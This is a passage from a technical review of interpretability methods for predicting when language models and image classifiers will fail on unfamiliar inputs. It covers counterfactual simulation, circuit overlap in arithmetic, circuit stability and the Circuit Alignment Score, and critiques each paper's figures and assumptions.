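Counterfactual simulation requires a high-level model of the task, and for two of the five tasks that model is enough to work out the answer. In the price task, anyone who knows the formula can check whether 9.50 lies between 1.30 and 8.55 and compare the result with Llama's answer. The other task, finding the name that appears only once, is equally easy. These tasks are useful for testing the method, but nobody would need the method to check Llama's answers to them.

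To work out the expected answers after an intervention, the researchers need to know which name's position the test prompt's variable represents. They allow it to be taken from either Llama's answer or the prompt. Working it out from the prompt amounts to solving the task, so if they did this, the near-perfect score of 0.997 for names partly reflects knowledge of the right answer.

The results for cities and MMLU are more relevant to practical use. The high-level models for these tasks describe how Llama carries a country or an option's position to its answer, but not which country or option is right. The MMLU model covers only the multiple-choice format, not subjects such as law or algebra. Counterfactual simulation still beat confidence when the researchers added the misleading option, though only by 0.04. Huang and colleagues suggest that automated tools could eventually propose high-level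 models for less structured tasks. DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions in the activations, which may not be true for every concept.

Counterfactual simulation can require a lot of computation. Llama often explains its reasoning before answering a price question, so the researchers read 98 tokens of its output. With ten verified prompts, the method would need about 980 passes through the network to check an answer that took 98 to write. The researchers did not run it on a 70-billion-weight model because of the computation required. They did run it on a 13-billion-weight model, where it scored 0.877 on ID city prompts and confidence scored at most 0.649, but they report no OOD results for that model.

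A developer who ran a labelled stress test, checking answers to prompts with a new currency symbol, would learn that accuracy had fallen from 96% to 91%. Counterfactual simulation only ranks answers, so it cannot give that figure without further calibration. But the stress test would not show which later answers were wrong. A developer could also use the test's labels to train a new probe or choose the best confidence measure. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with either approach.

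### A test on judging computer code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both predictors to a task where no simple formula gives the right answer. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged with a yes or no whether each program was correct. The researchers ran tests on the programs to find out which verdicts were right. With correct and incorrect programs given equal weight, the models' verdicts were right between 57% and 74% of the time. The researchers then tried to predict whether each verdict was right from the models' outputs and activations.

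Their high-level model has one variable, the language model's internal assessment of whether the program is correct. The researchers used DAS to find six directions that represented this variable, using only programs that the language model had judged correctly. For counterfactual simulation, they inserted each new assessment into 16 such programs. They trained the predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on the other two. The table gives the average AUC for predicting whether a verdict is right.

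| Predictor | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The results for Qwen agree with those of Huang and colleagues. The three methods that read activations were equally good in a familiar language, but performance dropped less in a new language for the two based on the causal variable. Averaged over language pairs, value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair by 0.042, a statistically significant difference. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

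Value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation on Qwen and needed no extra passes through the model. Campos and colleagues also trained value probes on random sets of six directions. In a new language, these probes scored between 0.48 and 0.61, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for probes trained on the directions found by DAS. The benefit therefore came from the particular directions DAS found rather than from using so few.

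It was harder to transfer predictors between two collections of problems, one of algorithmic puzzles and the other of practical tasks that use software libraries. When the researchers trained Qwen's predictors on the puzzles and tested them on the practical tasks, counterfactual simulation scored 0.453 and value probing scored 0.485, both worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.552. In the other direction, these two causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, close to confidence at 0.669.

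The experiment also weakens the case for using IIA to choose a predictor, because a direction can control the model's answer without containing much information about whether that answer is right. Huang and colleagues claim in their poster that IIA reliably predicts whether an answer is correct. They are more cautious in their paper, where they note that the relationship disappears as IIA approaches 1, since a model may compute some variables equally well whether or not its final answer is right. In gpt-oss, directions with an IIA above 0.9 predicted the correctness of verdicts in a new language little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58. Directions in earlier layers, with an IIA of only 0.54 to 0.64, had an AUC of 0.56 to 0.68.

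Campos and colleagues also found that Qwen's predictors mostly identified difficult problems. When they compared programs written for the same problem in a new language, the AUC fell to about 0.62 for all three activation-based methods, and the causal methods' advantage disappeared. Developers usually check programs by running tests, which can take a lot of work to set up. The predictors could help them decide which problems need testing first, but are much less useful for choosing between several programs for the same problem.

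## Arithmetic problems written in words

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found the parts of a language model that matter when it solves arithmetic problems in digits, which it does well. They then measured how much the model uses the same parts when the problems are in words. Unlike counterfactual simulation, this method doesn't require researchers to describe the steps the model should take.

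The researchers gave the same 2,000 problems to 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Each problem adds or subtracts two or three numbers, each with two or three digits. In English, "44 + 22 =" becomes "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", and they also used Spanish and Italian versions. The median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. No model did better in Spanish than in English, or in Italian than in Spanish.

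These were base models, which have only learned to continue text. Larger models tuned as assistants have a similar weakness. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and two other large models arithmetic problems with numerals from other scripts, such as Bengali and Thai. Accuracy fell by about 66% to 87% on average, although the models could usually convert the same numerals into ordinary digits. The most helpful prompt change the researchers tried was adding a list that matched the unfamiliar digits to ordinary ones.

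### Finding the numeric circuit

De Varda and colleagues paired each problem x with a version x′ that swaps plus and minus signs, such as "44 − 22 =". Let ŷ and ŷ′ be the model's own answers to the two versions. When the model processes an input z, its preference for the first answer is

m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z).

The researchers rescaled this preference as

M(z) = (m(z) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′)),

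so that M is 1 on the original problem and 0 on the swapped one. Suppose m is 6 for "44 + 22 =" and −4 for "44 − 22 =". If copying one neuron's activation from the first problem into the second raises m from −4 to −1, then M rises from 0 to 0.3.

Attribution patching estimates this effect for every neuron at once. The researchers scored the neurons at the last token of the prompt and averaged the scores over the problems. The numeric circuit is the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on problems written in digits. The researchers found a separate circuit for each language in the same way.

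The scores do not depend on the correct answers. This matters most in Italian, where the models are usually wrong, so a circuit for the correct answer would describe a computation they rarely carry out.

Overlap is the Jaccard index of two circuits A and B, the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If each circuit has 10 neurons and they share 4, there are 16 different neurons in total and the overlap is 4/16 = 0.25.

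A problem's loading is the sum of the numeric circuit's neuron scores on that problem. If a circuit has three neurons and they score 0.30, 0.15 and −0.05 on an English problem, the loading is 0.40. By this estimate, the numeric circuit accounts for about 40% of the model's preference for its answer.

Both measures require running the model on problems in words, so they give run-time predictions, but nobody has to check the answers.

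### Predictions for formats and models

The table gives the main results. Its third column shows how well overlap predicts which models are most accurate, and its last column shows how well loading predicts which problems a model gets right.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Median correlation of loading with correctness, across problems |
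|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the English and numeric circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. For Spanish and Italian, the share is about one in seven or eight. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would overlap by only about 0.005. Shomali, Victor and colleagues, in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, also found that a model uses some of the same parameters for mathematics in different languages, especially in the middle layers.

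Circuits for the same task can also differ a lot. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits repeatedly on resampled examples of one task and found an average overlap of 0.561. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66 for variants of the same task. Both papers compared connections instead of neurons, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that even if a model solved both formats in the same way, the overlap might be well below 1.

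In every model, the three languages ranked in the same order by overlap as by accuracy. However, low overlap may be a result of wrong answers as well as a cause. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues built one numeric circuit from 1,600 problems the model solved and another from 400 it failed. Correctness in the three languages correlated with loading on the first circuit at 0.30 to 0.38 and with loading on the second at −0.05 to 0.11. The second circuit may be noisier because it comes from fewer problems, but the result suggests that failed problems produce a different circuit. The Italian circuit comes mostly from failed problems, which may partly explain its low overlap.

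The correlations were computed across only 13 models. With so few, a correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the differences between the languages may be due to chance. The correlations may also reflect general capability, since more capable models may have both more overlap and higher accuracy on problems written in words. A developer could instead rank the models by giving each one a hundred English problems and checking the answers with a calculator.

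### Predictions for single problems

Loading was higher on correctly solved problems in every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers. The correlation was significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The medians in the table appear to cover only the models with significant correlations, so they may be slightly high. A correlation of 0.38 means loading accounts for about 14% of the variation in whether an answer is right.

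De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. When loading is low, accuracy is close to zero. As loading rises, accuracy rises, but the outcome also becomes less certain. For example, if accuracy were 2% at low loading and 50% at high loading, a forecaster could be nearly certain that the model would fail at low loading but could only guess at high loading.

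Failure is also easier to predict because it is common. Always predicting that the median model will fail would be correct 93% of the time in Italian and 64% in English, so a low loading is more informative in English.

High loading does not guarantee success, because besides using the numeric circuit, the model has to interpret the number words and write the result in words. The circuit includes only neurons at the last token of the prompt, so a model could begin its answer correctly with "sixty" and still get the next word wrong.

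Attribution scores are approximations, so the researchers also measured the effect directly. While each model processed the swapped problem, they set the neurons of the numeric circuit to their values on the original problem and measured how much of the original preference returned. This share correlated positively with correctness in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and the correlation was significant in 32. The correlations were much weaker when the researchers instead replaced the values of the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer. The numeric circuit therefore has more influence on correct answers than on incorrect ones.

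### Comparison with probes and answer entropy

De Varda and colleagues compared loading with four other signals on Llama-3.1-8B. Two were correctness probes trained on 2,000 problems in digits. The third was the model's confidence in its answer. The fourth was the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the answer,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the probability of token i. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.47. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 1, which means that the model is less certain.

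The researchers put all five signals into one statistical model and estimated how much of the variation in correctness each explained. They averaged these estimates over every possible order of adding the signals, because when signals carry similar information, the one added first appears to explain more.

| Format | Loading | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
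| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading matched or beat both probes in every language. The probes had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92 on problems in digits, so they performed much worse when the format changed. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had more success with a milder shift in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. Their probes detected errors in three-digit addition with over 90% accuracy, and in the steps of word problems with over 80%. However, the model wrote those steps as equations in digits, so the number format did not change.

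De Varda and colleagues stress that loading needs no labels, while the probes need thousands. This advantage is small in arithmetic because a computer can label any number of problems. They did not try training probes on problems written in words, and such probes might do better.

Entropy is a stronger alternative to loading because it also needs no labels. It takes less compute, since the model produces it while answering, whereas loading requires an extra run on the swapped problem and a backward pass. Entropy is the better choice for a developer who wants only one signal. Loading remained a significant predictor in all three languages when the other signals were included, so using both would be somewhat better.

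Loading also requires a format in which the model is usually right, though that format doesn't have to be digits. When de Varda and colleagues chose problems so that Llama got 80% right in each format, the circuit found in any one format predicted correctness in every other, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. They suggest using a circuit found in Python to predict errors in a less common programming language such as OCaml. Researchers would need a substitute for swapping plus and minus.

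### Circuit stability on longer problems

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun (2025) studied what happens when problems become longer or more complex but keep the same format. A model that uses one procedure for numbers of every length should cope with longer numbers, but a model that learns a separate procedure for each length will eventually reach a length for which it has none.

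Sun divides a task into subtasks and measures the importance of every connection e in the model for each subtask:

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)],

where L is a measure of performance. The resulting list of numbers is a soft circuit, which grades every connection instead of including some and excluding the rest. Sun then ranks the connections by importance and compares two subtasks using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If four connections rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one subtask and 2, 1, 3, 4 in the other, ρ is 0.8.

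A model is circuit stable at level ε if the average ρ between subtasks is above ε for every chosen way of dividing the task. Two subtasks have equivalent circuits at level α if their ρ is at least α.

In one case study, Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. With α set to 0.6, Gemma-2-2B's soft circuits formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, although the order makes no difference to the sum. Sun therefore expected accuracy to depend on the order, and tested the model on 1,000 problems per subtask. Accuracy was generally higher when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20%. It also fell steeply between some neighbouring subtasks in different groups, such as from adding two six-digit numbers to adding a six-digit and a seven-digit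 number.

Within a group, accuracy declined smoothly. Sun attributes this to small errors accumulating. If a model gets 95% of single-digit sums right and a longer problem takes four such sums, it should get 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the longer problems right. Curves based on this idea fitted two of the groups almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). But each curve had three adjustable numbers and at most eight points to fit, so it could have fitted almost any smooth decline well.

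A shared circuit therefore suggests that accuracy will fall gradually as problems get longer, while a change of circuit suggests a sudden drop. Sun measured accuracy only at the lengths used to find the circuits, so the study does not show that circuits for numbers of up to eight digits can predict accuracy on nine-digit numbers. The groups also depend on α, since all 64 subtasks form one group when α is 0.4.

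More stability is not always better. Sun tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on logical expressions such as "not (True)". When "not" is the only operator, adding parentheses never changes the right answer, but phi-1.5 used different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits, as it should, and its performance stayed much the same. A developer has to know which subtasks call for the same procedure before treating a change of circuit as a warning.

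### Which neurons a model uses and what they compute

Overlap, loading and circuit stability show which parts of a model matter for a problem, but not what those parts compute. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have no theory of why their predictions work or when they should fail. Sun notes that soft circuits can differ even when they carry out the same algorithm, but considers this useful because a model with duplicate mechanisms is likely to generalise less well.

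Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show that such differences can be misleading. They had five models copy sequences of tokens and varied only how common the tokens were. The search found different circuits for rare and common tokens, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Low overlap can therefore come from the search method, so researchers need to test each circuit on the other kinds of input before concluding that the model uses different mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues' replacement experiment partly does this by measuring the numeric circuit's influence on problems in words, while Sun compared only the circuits' structure.

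The same neurons can also contribute to both right and wrong answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in Llama-3-8B. One neuron responds to subtraction problems with a result between 150 and 180 and makes every number in that range a more likely answer. Many such neurons, each following a different rough rule, together make 158 the most likely answer to "226 − 68 =". The problems the model got wrong involved more of these neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

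*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives a different account, in which separate sets of neurons produce the hundreds, tens and units digits of the result. Loading cannot show which account is correct, or whether the neurons favour the right number on a particular problem. For example, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 supports the wrong answer 168 as well as the right answer 158.

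## Ranking 48 image classifiers by how stable their circuits are

De Varda and colleagues had to run each language model on problems written in words before they could measure how much its circuits overlapped. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to rank 48 image classifiers without any data from the unfamiliar source. They compared the circuits each classifier uses on different kinds of familiar pictures, and predicted that classifiers with stable circuits would do best on a new kind. Because they make this prediction in advance, the most important baseline to beat is held-out accuracy.

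The main test uses PACS, a set of pictures of seven classes, such as dogs, horses and guitars, in four styles, or domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A classifier trains on three source domains, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on the fourth, the target domain. The researchers used each domain as the target in turn.

### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels or circuits

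Source validation accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures from the source domains. In 2021, Miller and colleagues plotted the ID and OOD accuracy of many models and found that, for many distribution shifts, the points lay close to a straight line once they had rescaled the axes. This pattern is known as accuracy on the line. If one classifier scores 90% on source data and 70% on target data, and another scores 80% and 60%, then a third that scores 85% on source data should score about 65% on target data. Drawing the line requires some target labels, but if the line slopes upwards, source accuracy is enough to rank the classifiers by their expected target accuracy.

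Under some shifts, higher accuracy on familiar data does not mean higher accuracy on new data. In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on tissue images from some hospitals and tested them on images from others. According to the supplement, transformers that started from random weights averaged 93.4% accuracy on the familiar hospitals and 68.6% on the new ones. Those that had first learned to fill in missing parts of images averaged 91.2% and 83.6%, so choosing by accuracy on the familiar hospitals would pick the group that did worse on the new ones. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) also reports that lessons about network design drawn from accuracy on familiar data may not apply to accuracy on new data.

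Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses unlabelled target pictures as well. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, describe the rule. The developer chooses a threshold t so that

share of source validation pictures with confidence above t = source validation accuracy,

and then estimates

target accuracy ≈ share of target pictures with confidence above t.

Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten validation pictures right, and its confidences are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Eight of them are above a threshold of 0.65. If five of ten target pictures have a confidence above 0.65, the estimated accuracy is 50%.

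ATC fails when a classifier is confident and wrong. If it labels every sketch "horse" with a confidence of 0.9, ATC estimates an accuracy of 100%. Deng and colleagues found that ATC worked well on small photographs and on artificially corrupted ones, but less well for some architectures on bird species and on another collection of ImageNet objects. They recommend also checking whether the predictions cover a range of classes. Their preferred measure is the nuclear norm of the table P of predicted probabilities, which has a row for each of n pictures and a column for each of k classes:

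score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) · n).

With two pictures and two classes, a classifier that is certain both pictures show horses scores 0.71, while one that is certain the first shows a horse and the second a dog scores 1, even though their average confidence is the same. The measure can mislead if most of the new pictures really are of horses.

Agreement between models, the share of pictures on which two models give the same answer, is another signal that needs no target labels. Baek and colleagues showed in 2022 that when models' source and target accuracies fall on a line, their source and target agreement usually falls on nearly the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to predict target accuracy. If one pair of models agrees on 90% of source pictures and 70% of target pictures, and another pair on 80% and 60%, a model with a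 source accuracy of 85% should score about 65% on the target.

This method needs several models and fails where accuracy on the line fails. Models that rely on the same spurious feature can also agree on wrong answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, note that agreement can rise even when predictions are consistently wrong. They compared several ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. Their own method, which uses a second, broadly trained model as a reference, had the lowest average error, which was still 6.53 percentage points.

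### Extracting the circuits

The 48 classifiers combine four architectures, four training methods and three settings for regularisation, which discourages overfitting. One training method is ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all source pictures. The other three encourage a classifier to treat the source domains alike:

- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty when the best output layer differs between domains.
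- CORAL adds a penalty when activations vary together differently in different domains.
- DANN trains the classifier to defeat a second network that tries to identify the domain from the activations.

Every classifier starts from a network trained on ImageNet, and the researchers keep that network's weights fixed. They insert small trainable networks, called adapters, at three points and train only the adapters and the output layer. They then extract a circuit for each class in each source domain:

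1. Set one adapter neuron u to zero and measure how far the score for class k falls, averaged over that domain's pictures of the class:

Δ(u) = average of [score_k(x) − score_k(x with u = 0)].

2. In each layer, keep the neurons with the largest effects, whether positive or negative. For PACS, the researchers keep 30.
3. Set each of these neurons to zero again and measure how the activations of the neurons kept in the next adapter change. Draw a connection wherever the average change is larger than 0.0001.

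In vision transformers, the circuits also include attention heads. Testing every adapter neuron of a ResNet-50 takes 6,144 passes through the network for each class, though testing a random sample of neurons takes fewer.

*Certified Circuits* found that extracted circuits can change with the examples used, so Banerjee and colleagues also compared circuits from separate samples of the same domain. These circuits differed by 0.096 on average, where 0 means identical, while circuits from different domains differed by 0.501. Most of the difference between domains on PACS is therefore not sampling noise.

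### The Circuit Alignment Score

To compare two circuits, the researchers use a graph kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two networks of connected points. Their main choice, the treelet kernel, counts small tree-shaped patterns that both circuits contain. If T(A, B) is the weighted count for circuits A and B, the similarity is

κ(A, B) = T(A, B) / √(T(A, A) · T(B, B)).

If T(A, B) is 6, T(A, A) is 9 and T(B, B) is 16, the similarity is 6/12 = 0.5.

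For two domains and c classes, the similarities form a table S. The entry S_ij compares the circuit for class i in one domain with the circuit for class j in the other. The Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is the mean similarity of circuits for the same class minus the mean similarity of circuits for different classes:

CAS = (1/c) Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij.

The table gives invented similarities for two classes.

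| | Dog, cartoons | Horse, cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, photographs | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Horse, photographs | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The same-class mean is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 and the cross-class mean is (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25, so the CAS is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. If the same-class similarities drop to 0.4 and 0.2, the CAS falls to 0.05 because the classifier uses different circuits for the same animal in the two styles. If the cross-class similarities instead rise to 0.7 and 0.6, the CAS also falls to 0.05, because the circuits for dogs and horses are hard to tell apart. A classifier's final score is its average CAS over all pairs of source domains.

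The table S can also point to particular weaknesses. In one PACS comparison, the circuits for dogs and horses were highly similar, as were those for guitars and people. A developer could test directly for confusion between classes, but the table indicates which pairs to test first.

### Results on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet

Banerjee and colleagues compared each predictor's ranking of the classifiers with their ranking by OOD accuracy. They used Spearman's correlation, as Sun did to compare soft circuits:

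ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of classifiers and d is the difference between a classifier's ranks in the two lists. This form assumes there are no ties. If two neighbours among five classifiers swap places, Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

They repeated the experiment on Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in four domains, and on DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six domains. The table also includes centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares activations instead of circuits, and two circuit-based scores from Peng and colleagues, Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) and the Circuit Shift Score (CSS).

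| Predictor | Target data needed | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Unlabelled | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| CKA | None | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Agreement on the line | Unlabelled | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Source validation accuracy | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CAS | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| DDB, vision transformers | Unlabelled | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| CSS, vision transformers | Unlabelled | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

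On all three collections, CAS beat every method that doesn't use circuits. Among those methods, source validation accuracy did best, although it uses no target data. On PACS, the correlation for CAS ranged from 0.83 when the target was sketches to 0.93 when it was cartoons.

CAS may improve on source validation accuracy by less in practice than these correlations suggest. With cartoons as the target, the most accurate classifier was among the top five by CAS, the top seven by source validation accuracy and the top 18 by ATC. A developer who could label some cartoons would therefore have to test five classifiers instead of seven to find the best one. Testing two fewer classifiers would not justify the thousands of passes per class that CAS needs for each of the 48 classifiers.

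The researchers also generated pictures that changed gradually from art paintings to photographs. As the style moved further from painting, CAS fell steadily for all four architectures. This shows that circuits change with style, but not that the change lowers accuracy.

### What "weights alone" requires

CAS needs no target data, but extracting the circuits requires labelled pictures of every class from each source domain, even though Banerjee and colleagues describe CAS as a prediction from a trained model's weights alone. The extraction also uses adapters, so a developer with an ordinary finished classifier would have to add and train them, or extract the circuits another way.

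The number of source domains matters most. When the researchers used only one, CAS had no second domain for comparison, and its correlation with OOD accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. Many developers have only one source of data, like the collections behind the horse and bird classifiers. They would first have to divide that data into suitable domains, which requires some idea of what might change.

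A developer with several labelled source domains can also test behaviour by training on all but one domain, measuring accuracy on the one left out, and repeating this for each domain. This takes extra training runs, but it uses the same data as CAS and directly measures how well a training method handles an unfamiliar domain. The comparison omits this test and includes source validation accuracy, which only measures performance on domains the classifier has already seen.

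### An assumption in place of a proof

Banerjee and colleagues call CAS a "provably consistent" predictor of OOD performance. Their proof concerns what happens as the number of domains grows. Suppose classifier A would have a higher average CAS than classifier B over all possible domains. Let m be the difference between these averages, σ the standard deviation of the difference from one domain to another, and M the number of domains sampled. Then

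probability of ranking A and B in the wrong order ≤ σ² / (M · m²).

If m and σ are both 0.1, three domains guarantee only that the probability is at most one third. The result also assumes that the domains are a random sample of those the classifier may be used on. This assumption matters because the score depends heavily on which domains a developer has. On PACS, the average CAS across the classifiers was 0.62 between photographs and art paintings but 0.28 between photographs and sketches.

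The proof shows that the ranking by CAS converges as domains are added, but not that it converges to the ranking by accuracy. To conclude that, the researchers assume that a classifier with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher average CAS. They give a theoretical argument for this assumption only for classifiers with perfect accuracy in every domain, and otherwise rely on the measured correlations. A correlation of 0.88 is evidence of a strong tendency, but it also means the assumption does not hold exactly in the experiment.

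Banerjee and colleagues also prove that measures based on activations, such as CKA, can't distinguish some stable classifiers from unstable ones, because two classifiers can produce the same activations through different connections. The proof shows that such pairs can exist but doesn't show that they are common. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) found that the geometry of networks' activations predicted how well ImageNet models transferred to OOD data more reliably than ID accuracy did. They doubt that circuits are the best route to such predictions, since work on detailed mechanisms often fails to give clear warnings. Banerjee and colleagues did not include these geometric measures or the nuclear norm in their comparison.

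### Settings and figures that need checking

The correlations may be too high because of how the researchers chose the circuit size. The best number of neurons per layer was 30 for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet, and the main results match the correlations at these settings. Finding the best setting requires the OOD accuracies that CAS is supposed to predict. With the PACS setting, the correlation would be 0.78 on Office-Home and probably a little below 0.70 on DomainNet. Both are still higher than the correlations for source validation accuracy, so the choice of setting exaggerates CAS's advantage but does not explain all of it.

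In the tests of these settings, the reported OOD accuracy on PACS rises from 68.4% to 78.2% as the researchers keep more neurons in the circuit. But keeping more neurons in the circuit cannot change the accuracy of a classifier that has finished training. These figures may therefore be the accuracy of the circuits run alone. If so, the correlations reported beside them would not show how well CAS predicts the accuracy of the full classifiers.

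Other figures are also hard to reconcile. For DomainNet, the main correlation is 0.79, but the results for the six targets average 0.76, and an analysis of noise gives 0.725 for the same score before correction. Seven of the methods without circuits score exactly 0.05 lower on Office-Home than on PACS, which is surprisingly regular for separate experiments. The test of statistical significance used only ten random reshufflings of the data, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

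### A rival score that follows a single model

CSS had a higher correlation than CAS on PACS, 0.98 compared with 0.88, but Peng and colleagues designed it for a different task. They use DDB to choose between models before deployment and CSS to monitor one model afterwards. CSS measures how far the model's circuit on new, unlabelled data differs from its circuit on familiar data. One version, for example, treats the strengths of all the connections as two long lists of numbers, e₁ and e₂, and calculates the cosine distance

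d = 1 − (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖).

If the second list is a multiple of the first, the distance is 0, because every connection has kept its relative strength.

The researchers calibrate CSS on altered pictures to decide how large a distance should trigger a warning. The alterations include fog, blur, noise and cartoon-like effects, according to the supplement to *Inside-Out*. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this gives CSS validation data covering OOD conditions, which CAS lacks.

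In their own PACS test of CSS, Peng and colleagues evaluated one model, trained on sketches, on nine test sets. These are three random subsets each of paintings, cartoons and photographs, so they contain only three different shifts. Ranking nine such sets for one model is a different problem from ranking 48 classifiers on one target. If the 0.98 comes from a test of this kind, it does not show that CSS would be better at choosing a classifier.

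DDB is the closer alternative because it ranks models. Peng and colleagues report that it improved the correlation with OOD performance by an average of 13.4% over existing measures, and that CSS improved it by 34.1%. On PACS, though, DDB ranked models only slightly better than ID accuracy did. Across the supplement's 12 combinations of one training style and one test style, Spearman's correlation averaged 0.90 for one version of DDB and 0.88 for ID accuracy. DDB improved the straight-line fit more, raising the average R² from 0.77 to 0.86, which would help a developer who wants to estimate accuracy and not just rank models.

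ID accuracy therefore did as well in that experiment as CAS did in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, where source validation accuracy scored only 0.73. The mix of models probably explains much of the difference. Peng and colleagues included both transformers trained from random weights and transformers pretrained on ImageNet. Those trained from random weights averaged 47.7% on familiar PACS pictures and 20.1% on unfamiliar ones, while the pretrained ones scored over 90% and about 66% to 68%. Almost any measure of quality can separate these groups. A predictor's correlation on one collection of models is weak evidence of how well it will rank another.

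### Accuracy gaps that do not fit DomainBed

The training methods in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment differed more in OOD accuracy than earlier work would suggest. Ordinary training consistently gave low accuracy and IRM gave high accuracy, with CORAL and DANN in between. In the earlier work, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of datasets and programs for comparing methods that aim to work across domains. They found that ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods when all were carefully implemented and tuned under the same conditions.

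The results could differ because Banerjee and colleagues trained only adapters, with one learning rate and fixed penalty strengths, settings that may have suited IRM better than ordinary training. They also say they took the true OOD accuracies from the DomainBed repository. That is fine if they used its code to test their own classifiers. But if they used its published accuracies, which come from differently trained networks, the correlations would be between one set of models' circuits and another set's accuracies.

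These gaps matter because CAS could reflect the training method. IRM, CORAL and DANN all discourage differences between source domains, so they may raise CAS whether or not they improve accuracy on a new domain. However, CAS also ranked classifiers well within a single training method (0.89 to 0.96) and within a single architecture (0.91 to 0.95), so the training method cannot explain the whole result. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that most ranking errors occur between classifiers with similar OOD accuracy. If careful tuning narrowed the accuracy gaps between methods, as it did in DomainBed, such errors would probably become more common.

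The paper dates from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to replicate it. A useful replication would tune each training method separately, choose the circuit size without using target accuracies, and vary the random seed, which Banerjee and colleagues kept fixed. CAS would be most valuable if it could rank classifiers that differ only in their seeds, like D'Amour and colleagues' fifty, because source validation accuracy is of little use for choosing between them.

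## Explanations that fit familiar inputs and fail on others

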